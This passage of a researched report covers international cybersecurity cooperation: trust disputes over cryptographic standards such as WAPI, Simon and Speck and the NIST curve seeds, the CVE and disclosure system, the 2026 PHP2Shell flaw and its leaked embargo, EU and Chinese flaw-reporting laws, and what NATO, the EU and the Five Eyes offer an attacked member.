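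This split makes sense because a government that accepts a foreign certificate has to trust both the foreign laboratory and the agency that supervises it, which in the United States is the NSA. Manufacturers also worry, because a deep evaluation means showing designs and source code to a laboratory that answers to a foreign government. If allies with decades of shared intelligence work accept only fairly shallow checks from each other by default, rivals are unlikely to accept deep ones. A shared AI security standard could still follow the Common Criteria pattern, with a single text and separate testing in each country. That would better protect American and Chinese hospitals, although suppliers would pay for testing twice.

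### Three disputes over trust

Rivals sometimes fail at the first step too. In 2003 China ordered makers of wireless equipment to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi. China had a fair technical reason, because the encryption then built into Wi-Fi was badly flawed. But it kept WAPI's cipher (its method of scrambling data) secret and gave it only to a small group of Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them and probably share details of its own products.

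American officials and chip makers called China's WAPI requirement a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China postponed it indefinitely. China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, and published the cipher in January 2006. Within months the national bodies had rejected WAPI and chosen a rival design from IEEE, an American-based engineering association. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair. WAPI survived in China, where regulators later required phone makers to include it in phones with Wi-Fi.

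The cipher did better than the standard built around it. Now called SM4, it was added to an ISO/IEC encryption standard in 2021 as one option among several, after cryptographers worldwide had been able to attack it for 15 years. The cipher's country of origin was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the different result, but either the years of open scrutiny or the cipher's optional status might.

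Experts from countries friendly to the United States opposed two American ciphers, Simon and Speck, even though the designs were public. The NSA released the ciphers in 2013 for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors, and proposed them to ISO and IEC. Nobody found a practical way to break the full versions, but experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel complained that the agency would not properly explain its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker variants and published more of its reasoning, but an ISO/IEC committee rejected the rest in 2018. Another ISO/IEC committee adopted versions for radio tags later that year.

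The experts had particular reason for caution because the NSA had earlier promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency had put a backdoor in it. Anyone who knew the hidden relationship between two of its constants could predict its output. ISO and IEC had included the generator in a standard in 2005, so the delegates who doubted Simon and Speck knew that international review had already missed one NSA backdoor.

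The elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 drew similar suspicion for a quarter of a century. Computers use these curves to make digital signatures, including those that prove a website is genuine. Each of the main NIST curves is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime number. The value of b determines the curve. To show that nobody had chosen a convenient b, the designers computed it from the hash of a starting number called a seed.

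Hashing prevents a designer from working backwards from a weak curve to a seed, but the designer can still try different seeds until one produces a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the best story anyone had, in which an NSA mathematician hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, though nobody could find the exact sentence.

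In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers used the company's model Claude to find that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator. Its operator had started it from the computer's clock and tried one 20-byte sequence after another until a valid curve appeared. Valsorda reproduced the seeds with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The most widely used curve, P-256, comes from a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

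Knowing the method limits how much the NSA could have cheated. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described an attack that required freedom to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. But 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds, so even if the agency had picked the most useful second and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the Bernstein-Lange attack and leaves too few options for a backdoor. The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the rest.

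People don't have to trust Anthropic or the NSA to accept this result, because anyone with a computer can rerun the generator. The NSA could have given the same assurance in 2000 by publishing a few lines of code and the start times. Robinson writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's silence gradually reduced trust in infrastructure that much of the web depends on.

The curves became standard across the web despite the silence, and Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery. They relied on an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who thought it implausible that the NSA had known of a weakness that outside experts then failed to find for 15 years. Simon and Speck had no comparable record of outside scrutiny, and they reached the committee after Dual_EC_DRBG had shown what the agency was willing to do. The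 reassurance about the curves has also come late, since designers are about to replace them with signatures that can withstand quantum computers.

The disputes suggest that rivals and wary allies want to repeat a designer's work for themselves. They look for a public design, a reason for each number in it that looks arbitrary, and enough years of outsiders trying to break it. Foreigners demand all of this more strictly when they are forced to use a design, as China found with WAPI. They would ask the same questions about the pass marks and test sets in an AI security standard. Test sets are harder to publish safely than elliptic curves, because a developer who can read the test can train a model to pass it. National testers might need to agree on how to build tests while keeping the questions private.

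### Slow standards and fast risks

Outside scrutiny takes time, and attackers may progress too quickly to allow for it. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn in their June statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". ISO and IEC normally revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start earlier.

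ISO/IEC 27090 was published about 18 months after its draft of April 2025. Over such a period, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about five or fourteen times as long, depending on which of AISI's two estimated doubling times is used. In April 2026, when the draft had reached the final yes-or-no stage, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a whole simulated network. These advances don't make the advice in ISO/IEC 27090 wrong, because it concerns attacks on AI systems, but if the committee had included a test based on the hacking ability of 2025 models, that test would have been out of date on the day of publication.

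The Five Eyes agencies' practical advice is to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access, cut unnecessary connections and rehearse for a breach, and they say these actions "are not new". A standard that required them in 2020 would still be useful to a hospital now. Only the details go out of date, such as how many days the hospital has to install a patch.

Standard-setters could put principles in the standard and details in an annex that a smaller group updates. The standard might require hospitals to install urgent patches before attackers are likely to use the flaw, and the annex might set the limit at 14 days this year and three days next year. ETSI could publish the principles as a European Standard and the annex as a specification, both of which are document types it already has. The Common Criteria countries similarly keep a general catalogue of requirements and write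 separate profiles for each type of product.

Another option is to use a text first and standardise it later. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* gives the example of SPDX, a format for listing the components in a piece of software. Programmers developed it within the Linux Foundation, an association for open-source software, before it became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. Changes to Wi-Fi likewise begin in small task groups. Defenders can then use the text while delegates are still voting, though countries that join late have less say over its contents.

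Involving fewer countries would also save time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a group of like-minded states high on speed and low on legitimacy, and a global process low on speed and high on legitimacy. It rates a track that includes both the United States and China in the middle on both measures, and suggests incident response and recovery plans as a suitable subject for that track.

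An annex that can be updated quickly has two weaknesses. First, in Europe only the version cited in the Official Journal carries the presumption of conformity, so a hospital's supplier that followed a newer annex might lose its legal protection until the EU cited it. Second, whoever edits the annex can change what foreign companies must do without asking their governments, and countries that refused the NSA's ciphers are unlikely to give one agency that power. The editors could publish a reason for every change and give national bodies 30 days to object. That might satisfy allies, but between Washington and Beijing it would probably work only for details that each side can test on its own machines.

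## How do countries warn each other of flaws and attacks?

Warnings have to spread much faster than standards. Some concern a flaw that nobody has attacked yet, and others an attack already under way elsewhere. Most pass between programmers, security companies and national incident response teams, who have built up their contacts since the late 1980s, and few go through diplomats.

In October 2026 a leak concerning PHP put these arrangements under unusual strain. PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). Suppose the hospital's records server uses it too.

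### From discovery to repair

Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes it only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Google's researchers, whose practice many others copy, normally allow 90 days. The secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the flaw, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to act on the report.

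The flaw then gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Without one, the hospital's scanning tool, a German advisory and a Japanese patch note might describe the same flaw under three names. The American non-profit MITRE has run the programme since 1999 with US government funding. More than 400 organisations can assign numbers, most of them for flaws in their own products.

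CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544* (2026), the record of an earlier PHP flaw, shows how organisations divide this work. The PHP project assigned the flaw's number under MITRE's supervision and listed the affected versions. On the day of publication, CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, that attackers could automate an attack, and that a successful attack would have a "total" technical impact.

Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a method called CVSS. The score depends on things like whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage they could do. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The score measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is, so a hospital with fifty patches to install should probably start with the flaws that attackers are already using.

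National response teams turn these records into advice for their own countries. More than 800 teams from over 100 countries belong to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It began in 1990, after teams in different places had struggled to coordinate their responses to early internet worms. FIRST has no power to give orders, but it maintains shared tools such as CVSS and gives members vetted contacts, so that a team in Brazil can reach its Japanese counterpart at any hour.

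A fix often takes a longer route than the warning. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the programs that people install. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, described the route to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute versions of the Linux operating system, each have to release the fix, as does Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software packages. Everyone who builds on those packages then has to do the same. The hospital's supplier still has to test the update with the records system, and someone at the hospital has to install it.

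### One list, one funder

The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned the programme's board on 15 April that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. If it had lapsed, new flaws might have gone without CVE numbers while MITRE looked for money, though the old records would not have been erased.

The scare sped up several alternatives. Some of the programme's board members announced a CVE Foundation, which they hoped would end the list's dependence on one government. CIRCL, a response centre in Luxembourg, started GCVE, a system in which organisations can issue numbers without going through a central body. In May 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which EU law had already required it to build.

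The CVE programme continued after the extension ended, and PHP was still assigning numbers under MITRE in July 2026. The European systems mostly work alongside it. The EU database gives each flaw its own number but lists the CVE number beside it, and GCVE adds a prefix to existing CVE numbers. China's national databases also refer to CVE numbers. If Washington stopped paying, Europe would have somewhere to record new flaws. Until then, the hospital can still use CVE numbers to match a warning from one country with a patch from another.

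### Passing on the signs of an attack

A warning about an attack often contains details that the victim doesn't want to publish. Response teams therefore mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
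| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These labels have no legal force. A team that ignores them risks receiving fewer warnings in future. This matters much more to allies who exchange messages every day than to a rival that receives few anyway.

A firewall can't act on a labelled email, so STIX, a common format for threat data, turns the warning into entries that a computer can use. An entry for a suspicious internet address can include when the warning takes effect, when it expires and how confident the sender is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Other entries describe the attackers' tool and link it to the address. A companion method, TAXII, lets one organisation's computers collect these entries from another's. With both, the hospital's firewall could block an address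 minutes after a foreign team reported it.

The expiry time helps with the FBI's worry about out-of-date addresses. But STIX can't make a weak sign reliable, because an AI agent can rename files and rent new addresses throughout an attack. Signs based on behaviour, such as the sudden new accounts in the FBI's notice on Artex, should last longer, but they are harder to express as a rule that won't raise false alarms.

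### More reports than repairs

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws entering this system. By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. With twice as many flaws, that steady share still means attackers are exploiting about twice as many, or roughly 1,400 so far this year.

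The bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws its models found, including those from Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders a restricted model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives the count as 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were fixed. Some of the others were presumably reported too recently for maintainers to have dealt with them, so the final share should be higher. But a report doesn't protect a hospital that runs the software until someone acts on it, and its details could leak in the meantime.

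Small teams of maintainers do much of this work. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that PHP's security team had published 15 CVE records since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

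### The PHP emergency

A PHP developer discovered the worse of the two PHP flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, which a German government agency had paid for. The flaw was a deeper problem with how PHP runs out of memory, and nobody knew how to use it in an attack. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Because the team made decisions by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure" and says the team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

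Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains how the attack works. PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. When a request exceeded the limit, PHP stopped partway through its work, sometimes leaving internal data half built. Its clean-up code then treated that data as complete. By sending a web form with a huge number of parts, attackers could control when the memory ran out and corrupt the server's memory in a way they could exploit. On one common set-up, this let them run programs on the server without a password, before any of the website's own code had started.

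AI helped to turn the old suspicion into a working attack. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help find one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). Calif reported an attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Since three groups reported their findings within two weeks, criminals or spies could probably find the problem too.

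That was a reason to hurry, but the faulty assumption ran through so much of PHP that the developers had to change 390 files, and they finished only on 18 October. Meanwhile they helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the PHP team did not know. Distributors received the patch early, under an embargo, and firms such as Cloudflare could prepare filters to protect sites that were slow to update. Everyone was to publish on Thursday 22 October.

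The flaws stayed secret until about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, when their two CVE numbers began to circulate online. An anonymous forum post disappeared quickly, but screenshots of it had already spread. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws were real. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies survived after it deleted the original. The PHP project moved the patch release up to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, but by then the flaws had been public for about 23 hours without a fix.

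Response teams had to warn people about the flaws without describing them. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, came out that evening. It gave the CVE numbers, the severity scores of 9.2 and the release time, but no technical details. It advised organisations to prepare to patch, and to consider disconnecting exposed sites from the internet until they could.

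Rumours about the missing details were often wrong. Daubois lists a severity score of 10 and a warning about PHP 6, a version that was never released. The most popular advice was to switch off a setting that tracks uploads, which protected against the less serious of the two flaws. The official stopgap for the more serious flaw was to remove the memory limit on requests, so that an attacker could no longer trigger the failure at will. It appeared in none of the write-ups that Daubois read. Response teams could in principle have shared it under a restricted TLP label, but a leak would have revealed exactly where to look for the flaw.

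The distributor Chainguard published software packages containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the release. Attackers could then compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw, while most PHP users still had no fix to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) recounts that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Somebody outside the group had therefore stolen the details or found the flaws independently. This partly supports Lorenc's argument, but early publication mainly helped Chainguard's own customers.

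Governments reacted quickly. The NSA warned that attackers were "likely to weaponize" the flaws. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities also shut sites as a precaution. The European Patent Office and a Finnish public-sector job site restricted their services. InfoQ reports that server administrators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. With an up-to-date software inventory, they could have answered the first question in minutes.

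*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, but most early attempts seem to have failed, and the feared wave of break-ins did not follow. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Perplexity recorded what appeared to be the first success, on decoy servers.

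Later reports identified victims. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes attackers who reached scrambled passwords and login secrets at a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, links China to another campaign, which had targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete.

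By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. Whittaker credits coordinated disclosure with preventing many break-ins, but adds that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that the response explains the mild outcome, since a great many neglected, unpatched websites also escaped. Hunt's argument is convincing for mass attacks, but it applies less to skilled attackers who choose their targets, the ones a government ministry has most reason to fear. On the evening of 20 October, nobody outside a small group could know how hard the attack was, so taking most public websites offline for a day seems reasonable. Going offline would be much harder to justify for a hospital if its doctors could not open patient records.

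### When the law requires a report

PHP's finders chose whom to tell and when. Both the EU and China have laws that take part of this choice away from companies.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform. The team normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries, but can delay this if spreading the details would be dangerous. Amendments proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 would let companies use one entry point for reports under several EU laws, while keeping the 24-hour limit.

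Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The ministry passes the information to the national response team, CNCERT/CC, and to a centre under the police ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker.

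| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to report | Those that attackers are exploiting | All that the company learns of in its products |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Recipients | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |
| Onward sharing | Response teams in other EU countries, with delays allowed | CNCERT/CC and the police ministry's centre |

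The difference would have mattered in the PHP case. Calif and OpenAI reported the worse flaw in August, but no attack came to light until October, so the EU law would have required no report for most of that time. A Chinese company with the same kind of flaw in its own product would have had to tell the ministry by 13 August, and officials would have had the details for more than two months before the public had a fix.

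Evidence suggests that some of these reports reach Chinese intelligence. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced a route from the industry ministry's database through CNCERT/CC to partners that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) noted that Chinese state hackers used more zero-days in the first full year of the rule, and described the rule as a likely reason. Even before 2021, the security firm Recorded Future found that a database run by the Ministry of State Security was slow to publish dangerous flaws, and that the database's staff later changed the dates on more than 200 records.

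This evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to a specific company's report, and Chinese hackers may have found more zero-days because they became more skilled. But the route exists, and foreign companies have to decide what to share without knowing how often anyone uses it.

European officials also receive sensitive information. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the EU's plan would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or steal. The EU list is less dangerous than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that some attacker already knows, but it would still help attackers who don't yet know about them.

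### What still passes between rivals

Published fixes still reach users in every country. Two researchers at the Russian firm Positive Technologies privately reported flaws in PHP's database components, and the PHP team then fixed them, according to the firm's *PT experts have improved the security of the PHP language*. The US Treasury had placed sanctions on the company in 2021 for supporting Russian intelligence, but American websites can use the repaired code. CNCERT/CC remains a member of FIRST and works with the Japanese, South Korean and Australian response teams in a regional association.

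Chinese companies have found some of the most important flaws, but their government has sometimes objected to how they reported them. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that programs all over the world used to keep logs. The report went to the American foundation that maintains the component and helped defenders everywhere. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. This presumably made other Chinese companies more cautious, although the rule does allow them to tell a foreign maker about a flaw.

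Private sharing of flaws before they are published has shrunk more. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks. In 2025, after attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software around the time the patches came out, Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the details. It then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. The August 2026 open letter on AI-assisted defence called for more international cooperation, but all the signatories named in CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* are American or European.

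A published fix is close to what economists call a public good. One hospital can use it without leaving less for others, and the PHP project has no practical way to keep it from Chinese or Russian users. Germany paid for the 2024 audit and the United States pays for the CVE list, while rivals use both for free. Neither country would gain by stopping, because its own hospitals run the same software. The more serious problem is that everyone can wait for someone else to pay. Whittaker notes that large technology companies contribute too little to PHP given how much they use it.

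Fixes also carry a risk that ordinary public goods don't, because attackers can study them to learn what was wrong. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before. A hospital that installs the fix the same evening is safer, but one that needs three weeks may be in more danger than it was before the release. Publishing fixes therefore helps organised and well-funded defenders most, in every country.

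Early access is different, because maintainers can choose who gets it. A Chinese distributor of Linux that received the PHP patch under embargo would probably have had to report the flaw in its own product to the ministry within 48 hours. That gives foreign maintainers a strong reason to leave Chinese distributors out, even when the engineers trust each other. Chinese hospitals would then get their updates later than British ones, and attackers could use any infected hospital machines to attack Britain. Reports of attacks already under way are less of a problem, because they need not reveal an unpatched flaw. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed could carry them. Details of unpatched flaws are unlikely to be shared while Chinese companies have to hand them to their government.

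## What can NATO, the EU and the Five Eyes do for their members?

Allies can share information that rivals have to withhold from each other, and many have also promised to help each other after an attack. NATO, a military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe, can respond to the most serious attacks with force. The EU can pay for specialists to repair a member's systems, while the Five Eyes mainly exchange intelligence. How much this helps a victim depends on what triggers the help, who decides and how long they take. Suppose attackers have just scrambled the patient records of a hospital in Poland, which belongs to both NATO and the EU.

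### When a cyberattack counts as an attack on NATO

Three articles of NATO's founding treaty apply. Article 3 commits members to build up their ability to resist attack, separately and together. Article 4 lets any member that feels threatened call the others to a consultation. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Each of the others must then take "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force.

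In 2014 NATO's members agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. The North Atlantic Council makes that decision, and every member must agree. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. They have never said how much damage would trigger Article 5. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, recently repeated only that a large attack could qualify in some circumstances, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026).

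NATO is deliberately vague about which cyberattacks would trigger Article 5. If it announced that it would respond to any attack that cut off a country's electricity for three days, an attacker could plan a two-day outage. A fixed threshold would also force members either to act in a case that nobody had foreseen or to break their word in public. But attackers can estimate the threshold from NATO's past behaviour, and they probably assume that it is high because no cyberattack has yet led NATO to invoke Article 5.

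International lawyers usually ask whether a cyberattack's "scale and effects" match those of a conventional armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, adopted this test. An attack that made trains collide would probably pass it, but one that locked a single Polish hospital's records for a week probably would not. The manual's experts disagreed about attacks that cause severe disruption without physical damage, as most serious cyberattacks do.

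NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council declared the next day that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed on 2 October that it had, after American officials presented their evidence. Members then sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies. NATO has no hacking tools of its own and relies on what countries such as the United States and Britain offer, so some members might retaliate for a cyberattack with their own tools.

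### What NATO does without Article 5

A NATO member can get technical help without the allies first deciding whether a cyberattack counts as an armed attack. In 2023 they set up the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, which lets a country under attack ask for help. Other allies then volunteer experts, who mostly work remotely. Because this help is voluntary, a country such as Poland could not count on getting a certain number of experts by a certain time. NATO also has rapid reaction teams, but their main job is to protect its own networks.

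NATO is also building an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at its military headquarters in Belgium. Members agreed to create it in 2024, and NATO planned to have it fully running by 2028. Military, civilian and industry staff will work together there to watch for threats to NATO's networks and to the privately owned systems its forces depend on. For instance, before troops arrive at a port, they might warn the commander that its crane software has a flaw.

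Training takes place mainly at the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, which opened in 2008, a year after attackers had blocked the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. It is outside NATO's chain of command and does not rescue victims. In its Locked Shields exercise, national teams defend the networks of an imaginary country against live attackers. Participants practise offensive operations in another exercise, Crossed Swords. This year's ran from 2 to 6 November and had participants build and test AI agents, with an emphasis on human oversight, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). InternetUA reports that about 1,300 people took part in Cyber Coalition 2026, an exercise in protecting critical infrastructure and keeping command systems running during large attacks.

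NATO's cyber defence spending has risen tenfold, DiMolfetta and Konkel report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (2026). InternetUA describes a rise from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is still a small sum for an alliance of 32 countries, but members spend much more at home. In 2025 they agreed to devote 5% of GDP to defence by 2035, of which 1.5 points can go to indirect needs, including cybersecurity, according to The Record. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 members will reach the 1.5% guideline this year. The category also covers energy, supply chains and logistics, so a country could reach 1.5% without improving any hospital's security.

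NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's frontier cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO uses up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens a month. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. An agent that checks software may read the same code hundreds of times, and each reading adds to the count. The total shows that NATO uses the models heavily, but it does not measure how many flaws NATO has found or fixed.

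Results from European agencies are more informative. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that ENISA and CERT-EU used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84 (95%). That share is impressive given how many invalid or duplicate reports the PHP team has had to work through. The agencies reviewed source code rather than running systems, so the results do not show how easily an attacker could reach each flaw.

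Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real devices, and MikroTik released fixes. If the Polish hospital uses a MikroTik router, the fixes may have helped it more than any provision of NATO's treaty.

### What the EU can send

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a Cybersecurity Reserve of private security companies that have agreed in advance to help during serious incidents. The hospital cannot call on these companies directly. It reports the attack to a Polish response team, and if the incident is serious enough, the national authorities ask for support from the reserve, which ENISA runs. The authorities must receive an answer within 48 hours. If several countries ask at once, the severity of each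 incident and its effects across borders help determine which request comes first.

A reply within 48 hours is quick for an international body but slow compared with an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day. The reserve would therefore usually arrive after the damage, to remove the intruder and rebuild systems. Its budget is also modest, as the Commission gave ENISA €36 million in August 2025 to run it for three years, or less than €450,000 a year for each of the EU's 27 members. If a country doesn't need emergency help, it can convert the services it has reserved into security tests, which is probably good value.

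The same law lets the EU fund experts whom one member sends to another. Separately, a group of countries led by Lithuania maintains Cyber Rapid Response Teams of specialists from several national agencies. Lithuania announced on 22 February 2022 that the group would help Ukraine. Russia invaded two days later, leaving little time to find intruders or strengthen defences. Such a team is most useful when a government asks for it well before a crisis.

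The EU's treaties contain two broader promises. If a member suffers "armed aggression" on its territory, the others must help by all the means in their power. France invoked this mutual defence clause after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then negotiated each country's contribution separately. The second promise, the solidarity clause, covers terrorist attacks and disasters, including man-made ones, that overwhelm a member. It does not require a hostile state, so it would fit a mass attack by criminals better. No country has used it yet.

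### What the Five Eyes share

The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepting communications. The agreement contains no promise of mutual defence. The members' cyber agencies share threat intelligence and issue joint guidance, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. In May 2023, for example, all five countries described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was hiding in American infrastructure by using ordinary administrative tools. Defenders anywhere could then search for the same behaviour.

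Intelligence agencies can exchange secret reports quickly, but a hospital usually has to wait for a version it is allowed to see. The delay helps protect the sources that give agencies better information, because publishing too much could reveal how an agency learned of an attack and lead the attackers to change their methods.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement of 22 June 2026 is urgent in tone but does not promise to send help to anyone. Six agency heads signed it, two of them American. They called their partnership "deep and transparent", and addressed company boards and executives, urging them to use AI in their defences.

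In August, the Five Eyes countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), records a commitment to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for cybersecurity. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from AI tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. Each country had run its own exercise, and a joint one would be a harder test because officials would have to decide which country's hospitals to help first.

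Asian partnerships also promise more cooperation than help during an attack. At their November summit, the leaders of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) noted a rapid rise in cyber incidents and announced "enhanced Quad Cybersecurity Cooperation", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), but they announced no duty to assist a victim. AUKUS, which links Australia, Britain and the United States, covers submarines and joint work on technologies such as AI and cyber. The region's defence promises come from older treaties. The United States agreed with Australia in 2011, and with Japan in 2019, that those treaties could apply to a cyberattack.

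| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who decides | What arrives | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | An armed attack, possibly by cyber means | All 32 members | Whatever each member thinks necessary | Three weeks to full confirmation in 2001 |
| NATO's incident support | A member's request | Members that volunteer | Mostly remote advice from experts | Depends on the volunteers |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | A serious incident | ENISA, after a national request | Private specialists | An answer within 48 hours |
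| EU mutual defence clause | Armed aggression | The victim invokes it, and each member chooses its aid | Civilian or military aid | No deadline |
| EU solidarity clause | A terrorist attack or disaster that overwhelms a member | The victim asks, and the EU coordinates | Civilian or military aid | No deadline |
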